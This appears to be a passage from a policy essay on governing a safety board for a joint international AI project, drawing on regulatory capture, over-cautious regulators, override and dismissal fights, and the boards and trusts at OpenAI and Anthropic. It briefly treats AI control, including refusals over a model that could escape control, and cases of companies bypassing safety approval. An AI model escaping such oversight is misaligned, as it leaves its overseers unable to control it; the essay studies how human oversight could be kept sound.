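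Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases of capture. Historians can reasonably accept that, but a joint AI project can't wait for proof of intent, which may surface only after an accident. Its auditors should be able to investigate on much weaker evidence than they would need to accuse anyone.

Capture is also a matter of degree. It is weak if regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator. Moss and Carpenter, in the conclusion to their book, suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, so the FAA was surely better than no regulator, even if the House committee was right about Boeing's influence. But even weak capture can contribute to hundreds of deaths, as the two MAX crashes show.

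### A board that refuses too readily

The opposite failure is a board that refuses almost everything, because its members expect more blame for an accident than for a delay.

After Fukushima, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors, and most stayed off for years. Power companies burned more imported fuel and electricity prices rose, which probably caused some winter deaths because people heated their homes less. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) was only partly responsible, since courts and local governments also kept reactors closed, but hardly anyone would have blamed it for cold homes. A regulator that replaces a discredited one may also want to prove its independence by refusing approvals.

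The illustration used earlier to compare boards with governments can show the cost of both failures. In that example, missing every bad run costs 20 per decision on average, and stopping every good run costs 9.8. Suppose a captured board catches only 50% of bad runs and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. Its expected loss is

20 × 50% + 9.8 × 5% = 10 + 0.49 = 10.49.

This is worse than stopping every run, which results in a loss of 9.8. If the board still wrongly stops 5% of good runs, it has to catch more than about 53% of bad ones to be worth having.

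The table compares this board with others, including an over-cautious one that catches 95% of bad runs but stops 60% of good ones. The last column repeats the calculation for runs with a 0.2% chance of harm instead of 2%.

| Board | Bad runs caught | Good runs stopped | Loss at 2% chance of harm | Loss at 0.2% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful board from the earlier example | 80% | 20% | 5.96 | 2.40 |
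| Captured board | 50% | 5% | 10.49 | 1.50 |
| Over-cautious board | 95% | 60% | 6.88 | 6.09 |
| Every run stops | 100% | 100% | 9.80 | 9.98 |
| Every run goes ahead | 0% | 0% | 20.00 | 2.00 |

The over-cautious board does much better than the captured one when runs are dangerous. When runs are safer, its loss is about four times that of the captured board, which has the lowest loss in the table. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a lenient board is captured without first estimating how dangerous the runs were. The percentages are invented, and a real board's error rates would be hard to measure.

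### Signs an auditor could check

A joint AI project may make only a few large decisions, so its board's approval record will provide little evidence about capture. Even a board that wrongly stops 20% of good runs has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of approving five good runs in a row. Five approvals could therefore mean that the board is captured or that the project's managers proposed five sensible runs.

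Auditors would learn more by giving the board's staff the same kind of test as its candidates, with flaws hidden in safety cases. Suppose an auditor prepares 20 flawed cases and sets a pass mark of 14. Staff who catch each flaw independently 80% of the time would have a 91% chance of passing, whereas staff who catch only 50% would have a 6% chance. The test would take a lot of expert time, and it would work less well if the staff recognised it and tried harder than usual.

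Auditors could look for other signs in the board's records, although each has a possible innocent explanation.

| What to check | Worrying pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safety tests | The project's share keeps rising, as Boeing's did from 32% to 87% of certification tasks | The tests have become routine |
| When senior staff overrule specialists | They nearly always do so to let work proceed | The specialists are too cautious |
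| Where former members and staff work | Many join the project or the host's AI companies | Few other employers need their skills |
| How members vote | They follow the host's position even when the evidence points the other way | The host has better intelligence |
| Confidential staff surveys | Many people report pressure, or are afraid to | A recent dispute has soured relations |
| Reasons for refusals | The board never considers the cost of delay | The evidence is too thin to estimate it |

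The auditors should report to all nine governments, because a host that had captured the board would have every reason to bury their findings.

### Remedies and their costs

A second reviewer in another country could catch mistakes that the board and the host both want to overlook, but it needs its own testers and direct access to the model. European regulators relied heavily on the FAA's work when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and they examined its MCAS flight-control software closely only after the crashes. Independent testing would cost money and take perhaps several weeks per run, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. The reviewer could have the right to publish its conclusions and get an answer from the board before work continued, rather than a veto.

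If the board published dissents, outsiders would learn when it had overruled its own specialists. The FAA's specialists might have had more influence if the public had known about their objections earlier. However, a named dissenter could face pressure from their government or lose the trust of colleagues, so the board could publish the arguments without names and give the full record to the auditors.

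The 2020 US law requires former FAA staff to observe a two-year cooling-off period before representing manufacturers they oversaw. A joint AI project should extend its own paid cooling-off period to jobs with the host government, since a promotion at home could influence a member as much as a job at an AI company. Some good candidates would refuse to serve on those terms, especially civil servants who expect to return to their old ministry.

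None of this would stop the project's staff from controlling what the board sees. The board should therefore choose and pay the testers who work inside the project, and let them contact the board without asking a manager. This would be expensive, and the board would receive many trivial complaints. Partly to avoid that burden, the FAA let Boeing filter questions from the Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives, and so lost a source of warnings.

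The charter could discourage needless refusals by requiring the board to estimate the losses from each delay and reconsider the decision by a fixed date. Managers would probably use those estimates to press for approval. The board could limit that pressure by also publishing its estimate of the possible harm from going ahead, and stating the uncertainty in both estimates.

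## Writing the rules for overruling the board and removing its members

Even a board that considers the harm of every delay will sometimes refuse a training run that most of the nine governments want. If the charter allows it, those governments can vote to overrule the board. They can also get the run approved by changing the board's membership, which may attract less attention.

| Route | What governments change | What outsiders see | How long it lasts |
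|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One refusal | A vote on a named run | Until the permission expires |
| Dismissal | Who decides | A change of personnel, perhaps unexplained | Until the replacement's term ends |
| Budget cut | How much the board can check | A smaller number in the accounts | Until someone restores the money |
| Rewritten mandate | What the board may consider or refuse | A technical change to the rules | Until someone changes them back |

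Governments that vote to override the board are responsible for the run, but if they dismiss its members instead, they can say that the board approved it. Pressure can also undo a board's decision without any formal rule, as at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive and reinstated him within days.

### Chalk River and Linda Keen

The Canadian government used an override and a dismissal within five weeks of each other. A reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, made isotopes that hospitals need to diagnose and treat patients. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, ran it under a licence from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. To keep cooling water flowing if the power failed, the licence required AECL to connect two pumps to an emergency power supply. During a routine shutdown in November 2007, it emerged that neither pump was connected.

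The Federal Court of Canada's *Linda Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009) sets out what happened next. On 27 November AECL proposed restarting with one pump connected. The commission replied that this would require a change to the licence, and therefore a hearing and an adequate safety case. AECL dropped the idea on 2 December and revived it on 7 December. On 8 December the natural resources minister, Gary Lunn, asked the commission's president, Linda Keen, to hold a hearing immediately and approve the restart. Keen offered a fast hearing, but AECL had not yet submitted its application, which it then promised for 13 December.

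On 10 December the cabinet drew up a directive telling the commission to take into account the health of patients who depended on isotopes. Keen received it at 11 a.m. the next day. That afternoon the government introduced a bill in Parliament to restart the reactor, and it became law on 12 December, the day before AECL's application was due. The law allowed AECL to run the reactor for 120 days despite the licence conditions on the pumps.

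CTV News reports that the law's supporters thought the risk of restarting was small compared with the harm from the shortage. Keen believed that the commission had to enforce licence conditions in all circumstances. According to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*, the government replied that the commission had considerable powers to act on its own initiative.

Both sides had a point. The commission could amend a licence without waiting for an application, but it would have had to act without a safety case from AECL. Its legal purpose was to prevent unreasonable risks from nuclear activities, which gave it little guidance on the harm from an isotope shortage. The restart may well have been the right choice, but even 120 days without an accident would not prove it, because earthquakes that cut the power are rare.

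The law was quite well designed as an override. It covered one reactor and specific licence conditions, and it had an expiry date. Parliament took responsibility for it in public, and the commission kept its other powers.

On 27 December Lunn wrote to Keen questioning her judgement. He complained that the commission had not changed its approach after the directive, although Keen had received the directive only hours before the bill reached Parliament. She replied with an eight-page letter and a 27-page account of events, and asked for an independent review. Lunn did not answer. On 15 January 2008 the cabinet removed her as president but left her on the commission at about the same salary.

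Keen went to court and lost. The commission's members served fixed terms "during good behaviour", so the cabinet could remove them only for cause. But the law did not extend this protection to the role of president, and in Canada a public official serves at the government's pleasure unless the law or the appointment provides otherwise. The cabinet therefore only had to warn Keen and consider her reply before removing her as president. The judge added that if her presidency had carried the same protection as her membership, the government's failure to discuss the matter further or hold an independent inquiry would have been clearly unfair.

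This gap in the law mattered because the president ran the commission's staff and decided which members heard each case. The charter of a joint AI project should protect the chair as strongly as it protects the other members, or let the members elect the chair.

### Christopher Hanson and Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, President Trump first changed the nuclear regulator's mandate. His May 2025 executive order, the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission. It also ordered staff cuts, though the NRC could expand some teams, such as those licensing new reactors, and reduced the NRC's committee of independent safety experts to the legal minimum.

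The order gave the NRC no more than 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and caps on its hourly fees would enforce the deadline. The NRC would lose money on any review that overran, whatever the reason. An AI safety board under the same rule would have to give up income to keep testing past its deadline.

The order's defenders could point to the NRC's poor record. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks without regard for the downsides of such caution, although high construction costs probably played a large part too. In 2024 Congress had also told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. A government that thinks its regulator refuses too readily has a legitimate reason to change the rules.

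The changes were broad, and none of them required anyone to override a refusal. By September 2026 they covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). In November the NRC limited its expert committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, a change that the committee's chairman supported (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House also reviews all the NRC's draft rules.

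Three weeks after the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The email to Hanson said only that his position was "terminated effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The White House said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports. Hanson did not challenge the firing, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission,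 NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

The American Nuclear Society (2025), which supports nuclear power, also warned that arbitrary dismissals create uncertainty that could delay new reactors. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former commissioners and senior staff. One participant thought that the remaining commissioners would be more cautious about resisting the White House. Another expected the public to lose access to the commissioners' written votes, which would make such caution hard to detect. These fears come from people attached to the old system, one of whom saw no immediate danger to safety.

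A president who can dismiss all five NRC members at any time has much more control over the commission than one who fills one seat a year. But the NRC was never completely independent, because politicians choose its members, as the Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* points out.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that presidents do have this power over at least one such agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law protecting her allowed removal only on the same three grounds as the NRC's. Six of the nine justices held that this protection violated the Constitution, and they overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

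The majority argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame, and that officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. If the president cannot dismiss them, the majority reasoned, nobody the voters elected is responsible for what they do. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had created such boards to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

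The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar boards at will. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) includes the NRC among these boards. Ballotpedia reports that on the same day the Court voted five to four to preserve the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal at will. The Court relied on the central bank's distinct history, which an AI safety board would lack.

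The Court also left room to protect members of bodies that exercise no executive power. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) takes this to mean that, apart from the Federal Reserve, only agencies without real power can be independent. Members of an American board that only advised on training runs might therefore keep their protection from dismissal, but they would probably lose it if the board could refuse runs. After *Slaughter*, a president who disliked a refusal under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan could probably dismiss the board members who made it.

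Congress can still make dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a board can act. If a run needs four votes from a five-member board, a president who dismisses two opponents has only three members left, and the run cannot start until the Senate confirms at least one replacement. This works only if runs need the board's approval to start.

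*Slaughter* concerns officials of the US government, so it should not by itself let a president dismiss a board that nine governments appoint under a treaty. The case matters more if the project uses the host country's regulator, as ITER did in France. If the United States were the host, the other eight governments would be relying on a regulator whose members the US president could probably replace at will.

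### José Bustani and the limits of compensation

International organisations can remove inconvenient officials too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries obey the treaty banning those weapons. In 2000, its member states reappointed its first Director-General, José Bustani, by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005.

In February 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked Bustani to resign. It accused him of poor financial management, destroying staff morale and other failings. He refused, and two votes followed.

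| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, 21 March, on asking him to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | Failed |
| Conference of member states, 22 April, on dismissing him | 48 | 7 | 43 | Passed |

The Council needed two-thirds of all its members, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. In the Conference, fewer than half of the 98 participating governments supported the dismissal, but abstentions did not count against it. If they had counted, a two-thirds majority would have required at least 66 votes.

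Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international organisations. He claimed that the United States had threatened to withhold its funding if he stayed. *Judgment No. 2232* does not decide whether that was true, but it finds that the Conference acted at the "insistent request" of the United States and gave extremely vague reasons.

The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal disagreed and found the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that a fixed term protects an official's independence, and that this protection would be worthless if governments could end the term whenever they liked. Governments might be able to dismiss an official for grave misconduct, but only after giving the official a chance to present a defence to an independent body.

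The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay until May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. The judgment came in July 2003, almost 15 months after the vote, and the organisation had to pay, not the governments that had voted against him. A government that wanted a safety board member gone before a training run would probably be happy with that outcome.

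Later cases have not been faster. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that in February 2026 the same tribunal ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy heads. Its Director-General had ended their contracts shortly after she took office in March 2021.

### Making dismissal harder than an override

If overriding a refusal takes six votes and dismissing a board member takes five, governments that want a run will try dismissal first. The charter should make dismissal harder than overriding. It could require seven votes and a finding by an independent tribunal that the member has committed serious misconduct or is unable to do the job. A member's vote on a run should never count as misconduct.

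The charter should name the tribunal, so that nobody can spend months disputing its jurisdiction, and require a ruling within, say, 60 days. The member would keep their seat until then. That could be dangerous if someone had credible evidence that the member was leaking secrets, so the tribunal should be able to suspend a member within a day or two. One of the board's deputies, chosen before the dispute, would take over, so that the governments could not pick a temporary replacement who favours the run.

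The board needs a different protection when governments rewrite its mandate, because they must be able to correct a board that has the wrong priorities. Canadian law is a useful model. The cabinet can give the nuclear regulator binding directions, but only general ones on broad policy, and it must publish them and put them before Parliament. The 2007 directive was worded generally, but the government clearly meant it for one reactor. A joint project could keep governments from targeting a particular run this way by applying new directions and budget cuts only to runs that the managers propose at least six months later.

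### An override, step by step

With those routes closed, governments would have to use the override openly. A charter could set out the following procedure.

1. The board refuses a run in writing, or misses its deadline for deciding. At Chalk River the commission never ruled on the restart, because AECL had not yet applied.
2. Three governments together ask for an override. Managers cannot ask for one, because they might challenge every refusal, and requiring three governments prevents one country from doing the same.
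3. Those governments publish their reasons, which must answer each of the board's findings. They can withhold details that would help someone misuse the model, but the other governments and the auditors see everything.
4. Thirty days pass. The board can reply or change its decision, and outside experts can look for mistakes on either side.
5. The governments hold a recorded vote.
6. If the override passes, it permits one named run, up to a stated amount of computing power and with stated safeguards, until a fixed date.

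Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an urgent tightening of the rules lapses after 30 days unless both governments confirm it. An override should instead default to the stricter position, so that the permission lapses and the board's refusal applies again.

An expiry date protects people less when the override permits a training run. AECL could shut the reactor down again after 120 days, and a project can switch off a service, but a trained model still exists after the permission to train it expires. The override should therefore state who holds the weights afterwards, and the board should rule separately on whether anyone may use the model.

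Some of the board's refusals should be impossible to override. One is a refusal because the managers withheld evidence, which they can fix by handing it over. Another is a refusal to release a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall them once released. A third is a refusal based on a finding that the model could escape control or cause mass deaths, including in countries that have no vote.

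The board would have an incentive to put every refusal in the last group. To prevent this, the charter could require four of the five members to sign the finding and an independent reviewer in another country to confirm that the evidence supports it. If the reviewer disagreed, the refusal would stand, but the governments could override it. The governments could also remove this protection by amending the charter, so such an amendment should require all nine to agree and a wait of at least a year.

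### Counting the votes

With nine equal members, a two-thirds rule requires six votes, so any four governments can uphold the board's refusal. The rule should count all nine seats. If it counted only votes cast, four governments could override the board when two opposed them and three abstained.

The table shows how much the threshold matters. The last two columns assume that each government decides independently and has either a 50% or an 80% chance of supporting the override. The higher figure might apply during a race with a rival.

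| Votes needed to override | Votes needed to sustain the refusal | Chance of override at 50% support | Chance of override at 80% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 98% |
| 6 | 4 | 25% | 91% |
| 7 | 3 | 9% | 74% |
| 8 | 2 | 2% | 44% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2% | 13% |

A six-vote rule protects the board fairly well when governments are divided but hardly at all when most of them are under the same pressure. Real governments also influence one another, so in a race even the eight-vote rule could fail more often than the table shows.

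Weighted votes change who can protect the board. Suppose one member holds 52% of the votes and the other eight hold 6% each. The large member is almost 15 percentage points short of the two-thirds needed to override the board on its own. The other eight hold only 48% together, so they cannot override the board without the large member.

| Two-thirds of what? | Allies the large member needs | Can the others override without it? | Who can sustain a refusal |
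|---|---|---|---|
| Nine equal votes | 5 | Yes, if six agree | Any four members |
| Weighted votes | 3 | No | The large member, or any six others |
| Both | 5 | No | The large member, or any four members |

The large member's veto over an override does little to protect the board if that member is also the country that most wants the run. The board's protection then depends on how many allies the large member needs, and under weighted votes alone, three allies are enough. Under Forethought's proposed shares, the United States might not need any other founder's support, because countries that invested later could provide the remaining votes. Requiring both majorities would fix this, and Forethought already proposes a similar double test for major decisions.

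### Accountability and the temptation to use it

The *Slaughter* majority's argument applies even more strongly to an international board that nobody can overrule. If its members wrongly blocked a model that could have saved many lives, voters in nine countries would have no way to reverse the decision without an override. An override also gives a lawful option to governments that might otherwise seize the data centre or leave the project.

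But Canada's government removed Keen even after Parliament had approved the restart the government wanted. The power to override a board may therefore reduce the temptation to punish it, but some temptation remains.

The opposite objection is that governments will override the board when they most want a run to go ahead, because a rival is close or the model looks especially valuable. Those may be the most dangerous runs. At Chalk River, the bill became law the day after it reached Parliament, with the support of every party.

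The earlier comparison of boards and governments can help to weigh these objections. In that example the board judges 80% of both good and bad runs correctly, and its mistakes cost 20 for a bad run missed and 9.8 for a good one stopped. If governments override a share *g* of the wrong refusals and a share *b* of the right ones, the override reduces the average loss only if

9.8 × 20% × *g* > 20 × 80% × *b*, or roughly *g* > 8*b*.

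If the chance of harm is 2%, the override helps only if governments are more than eight times as likely to override a mistaken refusal (*g*) as a correct one (*b*). That would be hard for ministers who know less than the board. If the chance of harm is 0.2%, *g* only has to exceed 0.8*b*, so the override would help even if governments could not tell mistaken refusals from correct ones.

On these invented numbers, it is better to allow an override for ordinary refusals but not for the most dangerous runs. I think that is the right compromise, although it relies heavily on the board and the outside reviewer to identify the dangerous runs. Governments that don't trust them to do that will probably insist on an override for everything. In that case, eight votes would be a much safer threshold than six.

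### When waiting is dangerous

A 30-day delay could lead to deaths. Suppose criminals are shutting down hospital computers across several member states, and the project has a model that could find and repair the flaws they exploit. Last month the board refused to release the model because it could also help attackers. Since then the benefits of release have grown, and each day of waiting harms patients.

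The board should get the first chance to respond to an emergency request, and the charter could require it to rule within 48 hours, using whatever evidence exists. The board might let a few security teams use the model under supervision while refusing a public release. Some urgent steps should not need permission, such as replacing a faulty model with an earlier version that the board has already approved.

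If the board still refuses, the governments could use a faster override that skips the 30 days but requires seven votes instead of six. It would cover only a model that already exists, for named users and a stated purpose, and would expire after 14 days. The governments would have to hear the board's objections before voting and publish their reasons within a week. To extend the override, they would have to use the ordinary procedure, which they could start on the first day. The charter would protect the same refusals from this override as from an ordinary one.

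The fast procedure should never apply to a new training run. A large run takes weeks or months, so it can rarely help with an emergency that cannot wait 30 days. If the fast procedure covered new runs, governments would be tempted to call a rival's progress an emergency, and the board would have only two days to check a claim based on secret intelligence.

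## What safety committees and trusts at AI companies show

A few AI companies have given someone the power to stop a model, or to choose the people who can. These arrangements are the closest thing to a test of an AI safety board because they apply to frontier models. In the best-known case, in November 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to remove the chief executive rather than to stop a model.

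### How OpenAI's board lost control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and investors, mainly Microsoft, invested billions of dollars. The non-profit's board kept legal control. Investors had no seats on it, and OpenAI warned them that they would be wise to think of their investment as a donation. The directors' duty was to the mission of developing AGI that benefits humanity. They could have cancelled a training run, refused a release or replaced the management, and no shareholder vote could have overruled them.

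On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*), but gave the public no examples.

After four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had offered Altman a job and was ready to hire anyone who followed him. Many employees had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the staff's letter. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors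 who had removed him were leaving.

The board lost even though it still had its legal power. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the directors would have controlled a company with valuable models and hardly anyone to run them. Altman could have continued the same work at a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive is weaker evidence about safety refusals than it first appears. Safety concerns reportedly played some part, but a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors never ordered OpenAI to stop a model, and employees might have accepted a three-month delay to a release much more calmly than the loss of their chief executive.

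The directors may have thought that nothing milder would work. Former board members testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, and a board cannot judge a safety case if it cannot trust what managers report.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors who cared most about safety left, and so did leading researchers who shared their concerns. Fried was judging in hindsight, but the directors did make an avoidable mistake by saying so little. If they had published specific reasons on the first day, they might still have lost, but employees could have weighed those reasons against the value of their shares.

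### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve important releases of OpenAI's models by either company. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. By Kokotajlo's account, the board did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

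OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting and asked whether they knew about it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one of the three.

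The joint safety board's rules required its approval, so Microsoft should have waited. But Microsoft had a copy of the model and ran the servers, so it could start the test without the board. A joint AI project would have the same problem if a member state's own agencies held copies of the model.

The test seems to have done little harm, which may be why nobody treated the missing approval as an emergency. But a safety board that lets small breaches pass will find it harder to object to a large one.

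### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI's directors created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman, who left it that September. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. The other three members in late 2025 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

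The committee's present powers come from a deal with two state governments. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have gone to court to challenge the change. They agreed not to oppose it, on these main terms:

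- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings and receive its safety information.
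- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The third term gives the committee a stronger power than any that the board in Petropoulos and colleagues' European institute would clearly have. The committee doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a rule, so it can act on a danger that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its thresholds. But the term refers only to releasing models, not to stopping a training run or keeping OpenAI's own staff from using a finished model. Some of the worst dangers could arise during training or internal use.

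The committee's membership also creates a conflict of interest. In late 2025 every member except Kolter, the chair, sat on the company's board. If the committee decides by majority, those three can outvote him. They might have to vote on delaying a new model just after hearing how much revenue it should bring in. Almost all of the Foundation's directors are in the same position, so few of them can judge a release without also being responsible for the company's business. Fried doubts that the new arrangement constrains them any more than the old one constrained the directors in 2023. Gioino also reports Fried's view that Altman chose the current board, which oversimplifies, since D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman.

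As of early December 2026, the committee does not appear to have publicly stopped or delayed a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but he would not say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it the following month. Altman announced that delay and did not attribute it to the committee.

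Outsiders can't tell a safety committee that has privately improved releases from one that has approved everything. OpenAI could fix this by publishing a yearly count of its committee's refusals, delays and conditions, which would reveal nothing dangerous about the models. The safety board of a joint AI project should have to publish at least that much.

The committee's strength depends more on the attorneys general than on its own members, because OpenAI cannot dismiss the attorneys general. Even so, Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the terms so that it could sell its shares at a better price.

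### Ben & Jerry's

Companies have so little experience of independent guardians that Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, use Ben & Jerry's as an example. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

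According to Gioino, customers then organised counter-boycotts, and seven American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion from their pension funds. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors by giving the Israeli company the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's there. Later it spun off its whole ice cream business.

The dispute was about politics rather than danger, and few people would want a safety board to behave like the Ben & Jerry's directors. But Unilever got around them by transferring the disputed rights to someone else, and a joint AI project could do the same with a model. If the board refused a release, nine governments might hand the weights to a national laboratory that the charter does not cover. The charter should therefore treat any transfer of weights as a release.

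### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has separated the right to choose most of its directors from the ownership of its shares. It is also a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company's main innovation was to add a trust that holds a special class of shares.

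Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The filing describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
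| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The 50.1% can mislead people about who controls the board. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus from November, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote decides the other three. The founders can win only those three. However, Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trust may therefore be free to fill only three seats as it likes, one short of a majority.

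The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. With four trustees in office, three must agree on anyone new, whether the majority is of the five seats or the four trustees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee that receives the notice. The notice lets the company comment early but doesn't let it veto the choice.

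The main argument for the trust in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* is that its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can balance the public's interests against the shareholders'. In July, when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic (2026) called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The trustees' independence is an advantage over OpenAI's committee, most of whose members also help to run the company.

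Anthropic's trust is weaker on expertise. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them became known for AI research. Only Shah remains of the first five trustees, announced in 2023, and those who left include Paul Christiano, one of the best-known AI alignment researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees may have enough expertise to choose sensible directors, but not to judge a safety case.

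### Electing directors and stopping a model

Anthropic's S-1 explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They choose directors and give advice, so they can stop a model only through the directors. Four days before the S-1 became public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions, which seems too strong.

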